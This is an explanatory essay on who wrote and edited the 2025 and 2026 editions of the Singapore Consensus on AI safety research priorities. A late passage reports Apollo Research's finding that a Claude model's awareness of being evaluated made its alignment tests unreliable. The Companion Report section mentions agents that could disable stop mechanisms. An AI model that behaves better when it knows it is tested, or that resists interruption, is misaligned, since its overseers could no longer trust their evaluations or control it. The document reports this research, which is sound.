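# Who wrote and edited the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities

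## What the Singapore Consensus is and who commissioned it

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is a list of technical research problems in AI safety. It has two editions, one from May 2025 and one from July 2026. A different team wrote each edition, although AI safety researchers Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann and Singapore government official Vanessa Wilfred worked on both. Only the 2026 edition uses the title "lead writer", which it gives to Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev of the organisation Concordia AI. Galeev is not named in the 2025 edition.

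Both editions grew out of an invited meeting in Singapore, the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, where academics, company researchers and officials discussed a draft. Each edition opens with a page of contributors that lists committee members first, starting with Dawn Song and Lan Xue in 2025 and Yoshua Bengio and Mohan Kankanhalli in 2026, and names the writing coordinators lower down.

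### A research agenda, not a treaty

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) describe the first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* as a synthesis of existing research proposals. They took the proposals from the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the evidence on AI risks, and from thirteen other named sources, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI safety institute. In *AI Safety Newsletter #54*, published by the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, the editors remarked that the document breaks no new technical ground. That is fair, though a synthesis is not meant to. The document does add a claim about agreement. On its page for the report, the Singapore Conference on AI said the aim was to "demonstrate substantial consensus" on which technical problems matter, and invited further comment on what it called a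 living document.

The 2025 edition sorts the problems into three areas. *Risk assessment* covers ways of finding out how severe and how likely a harm is: benchmarks and audits, forecasts of effects on society, and metrology, the science of making measurements precise and repeatable. It also covers secure facilities where outside auditors can test a model without exposing the developer to theft. *Development* follows the usual order of safety engineering, in which engineers specify the behaviour they want, design a system to meet the specification, then verify that it does. *Control* covers how to monitor a system in use and intervene when it misbehaves, how to track AI systems across the wider economy, and how to prepare society for the changes they bring. Song and colleagues call the arrangement defence in depth, meaning that one layer of protection should catch what another misses.

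The borders between the areas are soft. Take a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons before they reach a chatbot. If the language model alone counts as "the system", the filter is a control on it; if the filter counts as part of the system, it belongs to development. (The caption that offers this example gets its own area numbers wrong, a slip that survived several rounds of comment.)

Song and colleagues restrict the document to technical research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. They exclude research on AI policy, and add that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* "not a policy document". It drafts no rules, but parts of it bear on policy. The 2026 edition makes society's resilience to AI failures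 and misuse a fourth area, adds a Companion Report on managing the risks of AI agents, and includes a note that sorts the research priorities into seven policy domains, from cyber misuse to child safety, to inform funding, standards and international coordination.

Both editions say that competing companies and rival states have reason to cooperate in "areas of mutual interest", which are kinds of research and information that a developer can share with little harm to itself. They give the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but still exchange information about aviation safety. For AI, the examples include risk thresholds and certain methods of verification. The argument is persuasive for those topics and weaker for others, which the writers concede when they say that the document also covers areas where the parties may compete.

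The Consensus is not binding. Its contributors speak in their individual capacities, and governments have done no more than acknowledge it. According to MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable*, participants at that later intergovernmental meeting "acknowledged" it as an important document for future conversations. Diplomats use that verb to take note of a text without adopting it.

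### Twelve questions and a scientific report

The 2025 exchange was the second meeting in a series. Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information, since renamed the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), held the first Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) from 4 to 6 December 2023. Its partners were the Topos Institute, a research organisation, and the Smart Nation Group in the Prime Minister's Office. According to MDDI's *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023), 42 delegates settled on twelve questions about AI.

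Perhaps four of the twelve concern safety as the later Consensus uses the term: how to make AI systems reliable, how to align them with human values, how to mitigate catastrophic risks and ongoing harms, and how to evaluate safety. The rest cover data sharing, regulation, fair competition, scientific discovery, education and disinformation. So the Consensus addressed one part of a much broader agenda in far more detail.

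The method also changed. The foreword to Singapore Conference on AI's *The SCAI Questions* (2023) explains that the 2023 delegates wrote the questions themselves over the three days. Two facilitators ran the event around that task, which Topos Institute's *SCAI* (2024), an account by one of them, describes as "joint writing". The 2025 exchange lasted one day, and its participants commented on a draft that a committee had designed.

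The Consensus owes more to the International AI Safety Report. Countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed in November 2023 to support such a review, and the first full version came out in January 2025. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counts 96 experts who contributed, including a panel with nominees from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. (Song and colleagues credit the Report with the backing of "33 governments", which seems to count the three organisations as governments.)

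Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and the research institute Mila, chaired the Report and had ultimate responsibility for it. Mindermann, also at Mila, was its scientific lead. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center was the lead writer; he is not credited in either edition of the Consensus. The 28-person writing group included Casper, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, who was later a writing coordinator of the 2026 Consensus. The next Report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), lists Mindermann as scientific adviser to the chair for the planning phase, from February to July 2025, and as a consultant after that. The first exchange took place during the planning phase.

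The overlap extends beyond the writers to the committee behind the 2025 Consensus. Four of its eight members had worked on the Report, Bengio as chair and Song, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang as senior advisers. Denise Wong, Singapore's nominee to the Report's expert panel, was an official at the agency that later organised the exchange. The two documents fit together, as one would expect from this overlap. The Consensus takes its layered structure from the Report and ties its chapter on risk assessment to the matching chapter there. This match is not independent confirmation, because to a fair degree the same people were continuing their own work. The documents do have different purposes, since the Report summarises evidence without recommending specific policies, while the Consensus sets out what researchers should work on next.

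### The Paris summit

In February 2025, governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. The first two summits focused on safety, but France wanted a broader event, more like the annual UN climate conferences. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a cool reception for the safety agenda there. *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 61 countries and regional blocs as signatories to the closing declaration, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

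The two governments gave very different reasons. A British spokesperson complained that the declaration offered too little practical clarity on global governance. US Vice-President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry, as Hallam reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025).

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, sat on the committee for the 2025 Consensus and was one of its writing coordinators. He told Euronews that the Paris summit "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety" and that Singapore's government had been "clever to say yes, there is an agreement", as Davies reported in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*.

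Tegmark is well placed to know the motive, but he was also promoting a document he had helped to write. The government's account only partly supports him. In her speech at the exchange, the responsible minister mentioned the Paris summit once, as the occasion for the launch of the International AI Safety Report, and did not present the meeting as a response to the summit. The Consensus is a list of research problems endorsed by invited individuals, which is a different kind of agreement from the political text that governments refused in Paris. An official can think a declaration useless or harmful and still want better tests for dangerous capabilities. The Consensus is decent evidence that experts can agree on what to study, but it does not resolve the disagreement between governments.

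### The host and its reasons

According to the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025* page, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised the 2025 exchange and MDDI supported it. IMDA is the government agency for the digital economy and the media. IMDA (2025) describes its mission as driving Singapore's digital transformation, but it is also a regulator that issues licences and codes of practice, and these two roles can conflict. "Commissioned" is a reasonable word for the government's part in the Consensus, because the host had decided in advance what the meeting should produce. Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, told participants that they were there to "co-create a roadmap for global AI safety research". Two IMDA officials, Wilfred and Wan Sie Lee, were also among the five writing coordinators of the 2025 edition.

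Teo gave Singapore's reasons on the same occasion. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025), she argued that citizens can vote for a government but have little say over who shapes AI. Singapore may not design the most advanced chips or originate the most sophisticated models, she said, but it could choose to "contribute constructively and not just comment from the sidelines". She also explained why it should contribute through research. Singapore had long held high standards in aviation, healthcare and finance, but the science of AI safety is still at an early stage, and much of the relevant research never reaches policymakers. Many of the right researchers were also already in Singapore, among some 8,500 people there for the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference.

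In 2026, Teo made a more commercial case in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*. She said Singapore cannot outspend the biggest investors in AI, so it means to compete on trust, and safety is a "vital aspect of our value proposition". She also said that a few companies and countries hold most of the advanced capability, and that everyone else may come to rely on systems they do not control and cannot fully inspect. Small countries may not shape AI individually, she said, but together they can influence norms and standards. She explained more fully than in 2025 why a state without a leading AI developer should host such a meeting, and was more open about what Singapore hopes to gain.

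IMDA's reasons are more practical. On its page *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, IMDA argues that investment in safety research has to keep pace with commercial progress and that cooperation lets countries make the most of limited resources. (The page dates the first exchange to May 2025, but it took place on 26 April, and the document followed on 8 May.) IMDA officials also wrote in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, on the OECD's AI policy site, that they hoped the Consensus would give Southeast Asian states a common language for coordinating research and regulation.

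Observers outside the government emphasized geography and diplomacy more. Damazo-Santos (2025), in *In Singapore, AI safety was never off the table*, wrote that Singapore had quietly positioned itself as a neutral hub. The Center for AI Safety pointed to the country's close ties with both the United States and China, which could make it useful in negotiations between them. The center's newsletter also reported that every government AI safety institute took part in the exchange, including the American and Chinese ones. The 2025 list of contributors only partly supports this. It names staff of the British, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes, among others, but lists nobody under the American institute, though someone from there may have attended without being credited.

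Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance from offices in Beijing and Singapore. Its founder, Brian Tse, also advises China's World AI Conference, according to the speaker notes for Concordia AI's *AI Governance in Singapore* event. Concordia AI has a stake in the argument for small states as hosts, because in July 2025 it published a study on how states with few resources can shape AI safety norms. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US non-profit that campaigns to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks. Tegmark co-founded FLI and is its president.

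Neither organisation is credited as an organiser of the 2025 exchange. That edition lists Tse, Ng and three people from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as individual contributors, and gives Tegmark's affiliation as MIT. In 2026 his affiliation is FLI, and both organisations supplied writing coordinators and secretariat staff.

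## The 2025 edition: the planning committee, five writing coordinators and the consultation

Twelve people have a named role in the 2025 edition. Eight sat on the Expert Planning Committee, five were writing coordinators, and Max Tegmark was both. Sorted by surname, the credits in Song and colleagues are:

| Name | Affiliation | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Mila | Committee |
| Stephen Casper | MIT | Writing coordinator |
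| Wan Sie Lee | IMDA | Writing coordinator |
| Tegan Maharaj | Mila | Committee |
| Sören Mindermann | Mila / International AI Safety Report | Writing coordinator |
| Luke Ong | Nanyang Technological University | Committee |
| Stuart Russell | UC Berkeley | Committee |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | Committee |
| Max Tegmark | MIT | Committee and writing coordinator |
| Vanessa Wilfred | IMDA | Writing coordinator |
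| Lan Xue | Tsinghua University | Committee |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Tsinghua University | Committee |

There is no editor, lead writer or secretariat, and Galeev is missing even from the long list of individual contributors that follows these credits.

The original page lists both groups alphabetically by first name, the committee from Dawn to Yoshua and the coordinators from Max to Wan Sie. Tegmark comes first among the coordinators because of his first name, and the order doesn't indicate seniority in either group.

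All eight members of the planning committee gave academic affiliations, at five institutions in the United States, China, Canada and Singapore. No company or government was represented on the committee, but two of the five writing coordinators worked for IMDA, the agency that organised the meeting. This put the two officials closer to the text than most of the scientists who attended, though it does not show that they steered the wording. The organiser was the obvious candidate to manage comments from more than a hundred people.

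### The five coordinators

At MIT, Tegmark moved his research from cosmology to machine learning. He also campaigns on AI through FLI, which asked laboratories in a 2023 open letter to pause training their most powerful models for six months. He was the only writing coordinator on the planning committee.

Mindermann, a machine-learning researcher with a doctorate from Oxford, had recently worked as scientific lead of the International AI Safety Report. He is the only person in the 2025 edition whose affiliation includes that Report, which suggests that he represented it as well as Mila.

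Casper was a doctoral student at MIT who studied how to attack, audit and repair AI models. He and Mindermann had both worked on the Report, so two of the five coordinators had recent experience summarizing a large, contested literature in a text that many experts could accept.

Wilfred had a very different background. According to Concordia AI's speaker notes for its later Singapore event, she was IMDA's deputy director for AI governance and safety and was on the founding team of the Singapore AI Safety Institute. She also handled Singapore's AI cooperation with the United States, the European Union, the OECD and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. She began her career as a diplomat, serving in Myanmar as first secretary for political affairs, and later led the team responsible for the national 5G network. Her degree was in political science and economics. This experience was good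 preparation for getting officials, companies and academics to agree on a document, though none of it was in AI research.

Lee also worked on AI governance at IMDA. Her work there included AI Verify, Singapore's toolkit for testing AI systems against governance principles.

### From reading list to consultation draft

The Singapore Consensus drew on the International AI Safety Report and thirteen other published sources that Song and colleagues name. These include the documents from the three AI companies and the UK institute, guidelines on misuse from NIST, the US standards agency, and eight research papers and catalogues, one of which is a database of AI risks hosted at MIT. The Google DeepMind document dates from April 2025, the month of the meeting, so either drafting was still under way a few weeks before the event or somebody added the reference while revising.

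Song and colleagues say that the Expert Planning Committee "designed" the consultation draft, which was the next step. This could mean that the eight professors wrote the draft, or that they decided on its outline and others wrote the text.

Other accounts leave the committee's job unclear. In her opening remarks, Teo thanked the eight by name for their "intellectual rigour in shaping our programme", which describes planning a meeting. The participant list that SCAI (2025) put online before the event gives Song's role as "Programme Committee". On the day of release, however, MLex's *Global AI experts chart roadmap for AI safety in Singapore-led consensus* (2025), a summary of the official statement, described the report itself as "developed by an expert committee". The three accounts can all be true, because the meeting's sessions had the same subjects as the report's chapters, so whoever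 planned the meeting had largely planned the report.

The draft then went to all conference participants for comment. Song and colleagues don't say when, so it is hard to tell how long people had to read it. The organisers had apparently announced the title before the meeting, on a holding page on the conference website that said *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* would follow the event. Organisers often name a conference's output in advance, and they could have dropped the name if the day had gone badly, but they had still promised a consensus before hearing the discussion.

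### One day in April

Song and colleagues count more than 100 participants, from 11 countries, at the meeting on 26 April 2025.

SCAI (2025) last updated the programme two days before the event. The morning opened with a welcome from the government and a keynote by Bengio on the International AI Safety Report and future research. A 90-minute session on developing safe systems followed. After lunch, there was an hour of breakout groups on particular topics, then 90 minutes on risk assessment and an hour on control. The final hour was for a summary of the main points and closing remarks.

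The three main sessions added up to four hours, which was not much time to discuss a text of some thirty pages. The large attendance gave the document broad backing, but an equal split would have given each of a hundred people less than two and a half minutes to speak. Most of the detailed criticism must have come in the breakout groups or in writing.

The sessions covered the report's three areas in a different order, starting with development rather than risk assessment. One paragraph of the introduction still follows the sessions' order. The wrong area numbers in the caption about the bioweapons filter may be another leftover, because they would be right if development were area 1 and control were area 2. An earlier draft probably numbered the areas differently, and whoever rearranged the chapters missed a cross-reference. There is little other physical evidence of how the text changed.

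### Twelve days of revision

Song and colleagues describe "several rounds of updates" in response to written and in-person comments. The report came out on 8 May, twelve days after the meeting on 26 April. Unless some of those rounds took place before the meeting, the coordinators had at most twelve days to collect the comments, revise the text, send it round again and have it laid out.

The introduction partly explains how the writers handled disagreement. They tried to include the terms and research topics that participants from academia, industry and civil society suggested. This is a sensible way to finish quickly, but it makes topics easier to add than to remove, and a longer list is less useful for showing which topics are priorities.

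Researchers use the same words in incompatible ways, so the writers added a glossary explaining how the report uses each term. They make "no claims whatsoever" that their definitions are better than anyone else's, so participants could accept the document without giving up their own.

The glossary also gives some evidence of who drafted what. It defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals and artificial intelligence as non-biological intelligence, and it gives chess as the example of a narrow ability. Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) has nearly the same definitions and also uses chess. The simplest explanation is that Tegmark wrote or supplied those entries, but the match is not proof, because a note under the glossary credits other authors for "intelligence" and a colleague could have borrowed the wording.

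Beyond such clues, the division of labour is unknown. Song and colleagues do not state who wrote each chapter, who ruled on disputed comments or who approved the final version. They use "we" throughout without saying whom it includes. They also do not define the job of a writing coordinator, who might have written most of the text or assembled what others wrote.

Most likely, the committee settled the scope and structure, and the coordinators did most of the drafting and revision. Mindermann and Casper had just done similar work, and eight senior academics in four countries seldom write thirty pages together quickly. But this is an inference from job titles and usual working habits. Tegmark belonged to both groups, so anything he wrote could count as the work of either.

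### Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute in 2025

The credits for the first edition show no role for Concordia AI beyond the individual contributions of Tse and Ng. Concordia AI's later event notes list Ng as its head of international AI governance. They also show that the organisation and IMDA had a good working relationship after the Consensus came out, since Ng was due to moderate a panel at the event with Tse and Wilfred. This relationship is not evidence that Concordia AI helped draft the 2025 text.

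Three contributors were listed under FLI: Ima Bello, Mark Brakel and James Petrie, whose entry also gives the University of Oxford. FLI's main influence on the 2025 edition came through Tegmark, whose position there was public knowledge. The Future of Life Institute's *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025), a newsletter from that summer, calls him the institute's president and Brakel its director of policy. The contributors' page alone does not show that the only person in both groups was the president of a campaigning organisation.

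How much this matters depends on how Tegmark used the position. FLI was then fighting a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the US, which Tegmark called a "Big Tech power grab". Advocacy of that kind could not easily have entered the Consensus, which leaves out policy research and has employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta among its contributors. Tegmark, like any of the other coordinators, could more easily have influenced the choice and framing of research topics.

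The Future of Life Institute mentioned the Singapore Consensus in its newsletter of 31 May 2025. In press coverage, Davies called Tegmark an MIT professor and "contributor" to the report, a vague description of his part that also applies to more than a hundred other people.

### Three lists of authors

The published report lists 106 individual contributors. The list includes all five writing coordinators, who are also credited separately, and Tegmark is credited a third time as a member of the planning committee. Counting each person once, the report credits 113 people. This is not a full record of attendance, because the list covers only participants "who contributed". For example, SCAI listed Joey Zhou of Singapore's research agency A*STAR as a participant, but the report does not include him.

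In June 2025, Song and colleagues posted the report on the preprint server arXiv with a different author list. It has 88 entries for only 86 people, because Wilfred appears twice and so does Lee, once as "Wan Sie Lee" and once as "Wan Lee Sie". The list starts with the committee, continues with the four coordinators who were not on the committee, and ends with everyone else, each group in alphabetical order by surname. Whoever combined the groups evidently removed Tegmark, Mindermann and Casper from the last one but overlooked the two officials, Wilfred and Lee.

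All 86 people appear in the original report, but 27 of them are missing from the preprint. They include Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, Jacob Steinhardt of the research organisation Transluce, and David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Nine of the 27 worked for governments or the OECD, including both people from Japan's AI safety institute. The preprint also omits the only contributor from Anthropic, Erik Jones, and the only one from Meta, Elizabeth Hilbert, so it lists nobody from either company.

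The gaps are unexplained. Some people may have needed their employer's permission to sign an academic paper, or not answered an email in time. The missing names are not good evidence that anyone withdrew support, particularly as many other officials and company researchers stayed on the list.

A journal version published in August 2025 listed only twelve names, again in a different order. That number matches the combined size of the committee and the coordinators, counting Tegmark once. The shorter list is closer to the group responsible for the document, but it merges two roles that the original report separates.

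These differences matter because academics usually identify a work by its first author. The preprint lists Bengio first because his surname begins with B, while the report's own committee list puts him last because his first name begins with Y. The preprint's usual short form is therefore "Bengio et al.", and a reader could easily take him for the main drafter, especially since he had chaired the International AI Safety Report and gave the keynote in Singapore. His credited role in 2025 was as one of eight people who designed the consultation draft. The short form leaves out all five people credited with coordinating the writing, Tegmark (listed sixth), Mindermann, Casper, Wilfred and Lee, as well as everyone who sent in a comment.

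## The 2026 edition: three lead writers, a steering committee and a secretariat

The organisers of the first edition had called it a living document, so a revision was likely. The note that Singapore's AI Safety Institute posted with the report by Song and colleagues did not say when the revision would come or who would write it.

### Two preparatory workshops

IMDA and several non-profits gathered views at smaller events before the next exchange. Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum (which organises dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists) and the Singapore AI Safety Hub (a local centre for safety researchers) hosted one of these, a discussion workshop in Singapore, with IMDA's support. According to their invitation, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, participants would hear an overview of the 2025 edition, discuss which priorities needed updating, look for neglected topics in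 small groups, and finally decide what the "next iteration" should emphasize.

The hosts vetted registrations but welcomed ethicists and industry practitioners as well as technical researchers, and required no prior knowledge of the Consensus. Thirty-eight people signed up. The exact date is uncertain, but the hosts asked what had changed "since 2025", which suggests early 2026. Concordia AI and IMDA were cooperating by January of that year. SGInnovate's *Frontier AI Safety in 2026* announces an afternoon of talks on 22 January, hosted by Concordia AI with IMDA's support.

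AI Safety Connect, a group that promotes coordination between AI companies, held the other workshop behind closed doors, with IMDA as co-host. It invited academics and experts from Eastern and Western AI companies, and had help from AI safety centres in France and Beijing. AI Safety Connect's *Frontier Labs AI Safety Workshop* says the organisers wanted participants to develop a shared vocabulary and some trust in one another, and calls this a "vital preparatory step for the Singapore Consensus Version 2".

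The 2026 edition's account of how it was made mentions neither workshop, and it is hard to tell whether the workshops changed the text. People from all four non-profits are among the edition's credited participants, so they had other chances to comment.

### The exchange in May 2026

The second International Scientific Exchange took place at a hotel on Sentosa, an island off Singapore's south coast. IMDA gives the dates as 17 to 19 May, while Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) give 18 to 19 May. The 17th probably had a smaller programme, because the government's transcript of Teo's opening speech on the 18th describes the event as the "Main Conference". More than 100 people from 13 countries took part, compared with 11 countries in 2025.

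In that speech, Teo said she was "encouraged by offers of funding" for the research projects that the Consensus prioritises, but she did not name a funder or an amount. If the money arrives, the writers' choices will matter more than in a purely advisory list, since researchers could cite the document when they apply for grants. The workshop hosts had already told potential participants that the priorities would guide funding decisions.

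Teo said she had met Tegmark that morning and they had discussed how timely the work begun a year earlier had proved. Tegmark was no longer a writing coordinator, but he was evidently still close to the project. Teo also said the UN Development Programme was working with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub to connect the discussions with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The new edition is dated July 2026, without a day, so the writers had at least six weeks after the exchange, compared with twelve days in 2025. They used some of that time to add material to the Companion Report, which cites a Google DeepMind announcement from 11 June and a Huawei guideline from 12 June.

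### Seven writing coordinators

Bengio and colleagues divide the work among more people than the first edition did, and under more titles:

| Role | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | Expert Planning Committee (8 people) | Steering Committee (14 people) |
| Lead writers | None | Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann, Oskar Galeev |
| Other writing coordinators | Max Tegmark, Sören Mindermann, Stephen Casper, Vanessa Wilfred, Lee Wan Sie | Ima (Imane) Bello, Kwan Yee Ng, Vanessa Wilfred, Erica Liaw |
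| Secretariat | None | Lee Chein Inn, Lin Wanxuan, Ng En Qi, Erica Liaw, Kwan Yee Ng, Jonathan Lee, José Villalobos |
| Everyone credited, counted once | 113 | 120 |

(Lee Wan Sie is the official whom the 2025 edition calls Wan Sie Lee. The 2026 edition puts many Chinese surnames first.)

Casper has moved to Harvard University and Mindermann to the University of Cambridge. They are the only two coordinators from universities.

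Galeev, the third lead writer, works for Concordia AI. The credits do not include his job title or earlier career, so it is not clear from them why he became a lead writer ahead of colleagues with a longer connection to the project. One was Ng, Concordia AI's head of international AI governance, who had worked on both the International AI Safety Report and the 2025 Consensus.

Bello, of FLI, was also an individual contributor in 2025. She had led FLI's work on the international AI summits, so she knew the diplomatic setting in which governments would read the document. Liaw works for IMDA and, like Galeev, has no credit in the first edition. Her position at the agency is not stated either. Wilfred is the only person with exactly the same role in both editions.

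The title "lead writer" shows who had the main responsibility for the text, which the first edition left unclear, but not who led which chapter. The three names are not in alphabetical order, so someone chose the order, perhaps just to put the two returning writers first.

No government official is a lead writer. IMDA still has two coordinators, but the total has risen from five to seven.

### The committee moves from designing to commenting

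All eight members of the 2025 planning committee joined the new Steering Committee, along with six other people:

- Mohan Kankanhalli, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore
- Lee Wan Sie of IMDA
- Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded
- Brian Tse of Concordia AI
- Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science
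- Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab

Lee had been a writing coordinator in 2025, and Kankanhalli, Meserole and Tse had been individual contributors. Yao and Zhou were new to the Consensus.

The committee is no longer purely academic, as it includes an official from the host agency and someone from an organisation that the largest American AI companies set up. Tegmark is now listed under FLI, which shows readers that he holds a position at a campaigning organisation. The committee also has more members from Chinese institutions, which strengthens the document's claim to speak for researchers on both sides of the main geopolitical divide.

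The committee was larger in 2026, but its stated role was more limited. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) say that the planning committee "designed" the first consultation draft. Bengio and colleagues say only that the 2026 draft went to the Steering Committee and all conference participants for comment. The people who designed the first edition therefore had the same stated role in 2026 as everyone else at the meeting.

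In practice, a comment from Bengio or Russell surely counted for more than most. The steering committee's name also suggests that it had some authority over the direction of the work, and its members may have agreed on a plan before drafting began. But an update needs less planning than a new document. The writers already had a structure, a glossary and thirty pages of text, so it made sense to have a few people revise the text and ask the professors to check it.

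Tegmark and Lee both moved from writing roles to the Steering Committee, though Tegmark already had a seat on it. Nobody on the committee is now also a writing coordinator.

The 2026 edition lists the Steering Committee first, in alphabetical order by surname, so the first name doesn't indicate who led the writing. Bengio is again first, and Casper is fifteenth.

### Ten of twelve from three organisations

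The secretariat has four people from IMDA, two from Concordia AI and one from FLI. Bengio and colleagues do not say what the secretariat did. A secretariat normally organises the meeting, sends out drafts and collects comments, and somebody probably did all this in 2025 without a credit.

Liaw and Ng belong to both the secretariat and the writing group, so some of the people who handled the participants' comments probably also decided what to do about them. According to Concordia AI, Jonathan Lee, the other member from the organisation, had worked on foreign affairs and defence for the Singapore government and co-wrote its study of AI safety in Singapore.

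Twelve people wrote the document or staffed the secretariat, counting Liaw and Ng once. Five work for IMDA, three for Concordia AI and two for FLI. The other two are Casper and Mindermann. Including the Steering Committee, 26 people had a named role, and 13 of them came from these three organisations.

This is the biggest change from 2025, when Concordia AI and FLI had no formal part in the writing. These organisations could assign paid staff to a job that academics usually do in their spare time, but the change also gives them more influence over a text presented as the view of the scientific community. The range of organisations offers some protection, because a Singaporean regulator, a social enterprise with an office in Beijing and an American campaign group are unlikely to want the same things from the document.

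The wider group changed even more than the leadership. Only 19 of the 94 people whom the 2026 edition lists simply as contributors were also individual contributors in 2025, so most people who commented on the second edition had not been credited on the first. The planning committee and three of the five original coordinators provided continuity.

### What the writers kept

Bengio and colleagues call the document an update, and it keeps much of the old text. The argument for cooperation between competitors is almost unchanged, as is the structure of the chapter on development.

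Tegmark is no longer on the writing team, but the glossary keeps all fifteen definitions from 2025, including those that resemble passages in his book. It adds one term, "open-weight AI model", for a model whose trained parameters anyone can download.

Some of the old material seems to have survived by accident. The page about the 2026 process has a photograph captioned as showing the participants of the 2025 meeting. The introduction still says that opportunities for cooperation "span sections 1-3", although the new fourth chapter adds two more, shared incident reporting and common standards for AI agents. The writers also call the first meeting "SCAI 2025" in some chapters and "ISE 2025" in others. These slips are harmless, but they suggest that several people edited an old file and nobody checked the whole document at the end.

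### What they rewrote

The main chapters changed far more. Each now opens with the most important developments since 2025 and the research needed in response. Most sections begin with brief notes on recent progress and an approach's advantages and difficulties. This structure makes the document easier to update again and requires the writers to explain why a topic is urgent.

The writers cut the risk assessment chapter from seven sections to five. They dropped the separate section on metrology and moved dangerous capabilities into a broader section on evaluating systems. That section has a new passage on "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, a safety test can be worthless. The writers cite Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. It found so much evaluation awareness in Anthropic's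 Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

The tone is also more alarmed. The writers say that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years". They report fears among scientists that some AI systems could soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". The 2025 edition also covered dangerous capabilities and loss of control, but the 2026 edition gives much shorter timescales for them.

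The new fourth area, societal resilience, includes material from the first edition, whose chapter on control had sections on resilience and on monitoring the wider AI ecosystem. The 2026 writers moved these sections into their own chapter because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also added a section on infrastructure and institutions for AI agents, such as digital credentials that identify which agent took an action.

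The writers expanded the old material as well as moving it under new headings. For example, the section on ecosystem monitoring now covers AI companies' use of their own unreleased models to develop and oversee other models. The writers want ways to measure how much of this work is automated, and secure systems for telling outside authorities about the most consequential uses.

Two shorter parts are entirely new: a conclusion and a four-page guide for policymakers, which comes before the main text. The guide has no separate author. For each of its seven policy domains, it explains what is at stake, lists the most urgent research and points to the relevant sections. On child safety, for instance, it says that the science is fairly mature and that the main obstacles are standards, adoption and safeguards that users can remove. Its page heading, "Implications for policymakers", seems inconsistent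 with the writers' insistence that the Consensus is not a policy document.

### Who wrote the Companion Report

The Companion Report on Agentic Risk Management fills the last 35 of the edition's 96 pages. It covers AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The main report lists unsolved research problems, while the Companion Report collects companies' current practices and governments' existing recommendations.

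It arranges this material under ten principles. "Least privilege", for example, means an agent should have only the permissions its task requires. "Interruptibility" means people can stop an agent and the agent cannot disable the stop mechanism. For each principle, the writers compare official rules and guidance, mainly from the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union, and describe how companies apply it.

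The section on human oversight shows why this is useful. Several companies told the US government or wrote in their own documents that people who must approve every action soon stop reading the requests. The writers therefore favour making human approval depend on how risky and reversible an action is.

The Companion Report has no separate writing credit in its introduction or closing pages. The introduction refers readers to the contributors listed at the front of the edition, so the same credits cover both parts. Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*, a web page that also includes a short summary of the Consensus, treats the Companion Report as part of the 2026 edition and names no authors for it.

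The Companion Report contains some signs that a different group drafted it. It cites sources in a different style from the main report and doesn't use the main glossary's definition of an AI agent. Instead, it uses one from the International Telecommunication Union, based on perception, planning, memory and execution. The Companion Report also says its draft went to the "Expert Planning Committee", a body that existed only in 2025. The writers presumably meant the Steering Committee. They also thank "other expert reviewers" without naming them.

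The Companion Report's references suggest that its main drafters came from Concordia AI. Eighteen of the 124 have Chinese titles, including government notices, draft standards and company documentation that few English-speaking researchers would know. Concordia AI specialises in this material, so Galeev and Ng are the likeliest main drafters. A leading part in the Companion Report would also explain why Galeev is a lead writer.

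This is far from certain. IMDA had its own expertise and published a new version of its governance framework for AI agents on 20 May 2026, the day after the exchange ended. Wilfred or Liaw could easily have drafted the comparisons of official guidance, and Casper had also done research on agents. Readers can accurately credit the Companion Report only to the whole team.

### After July 2026

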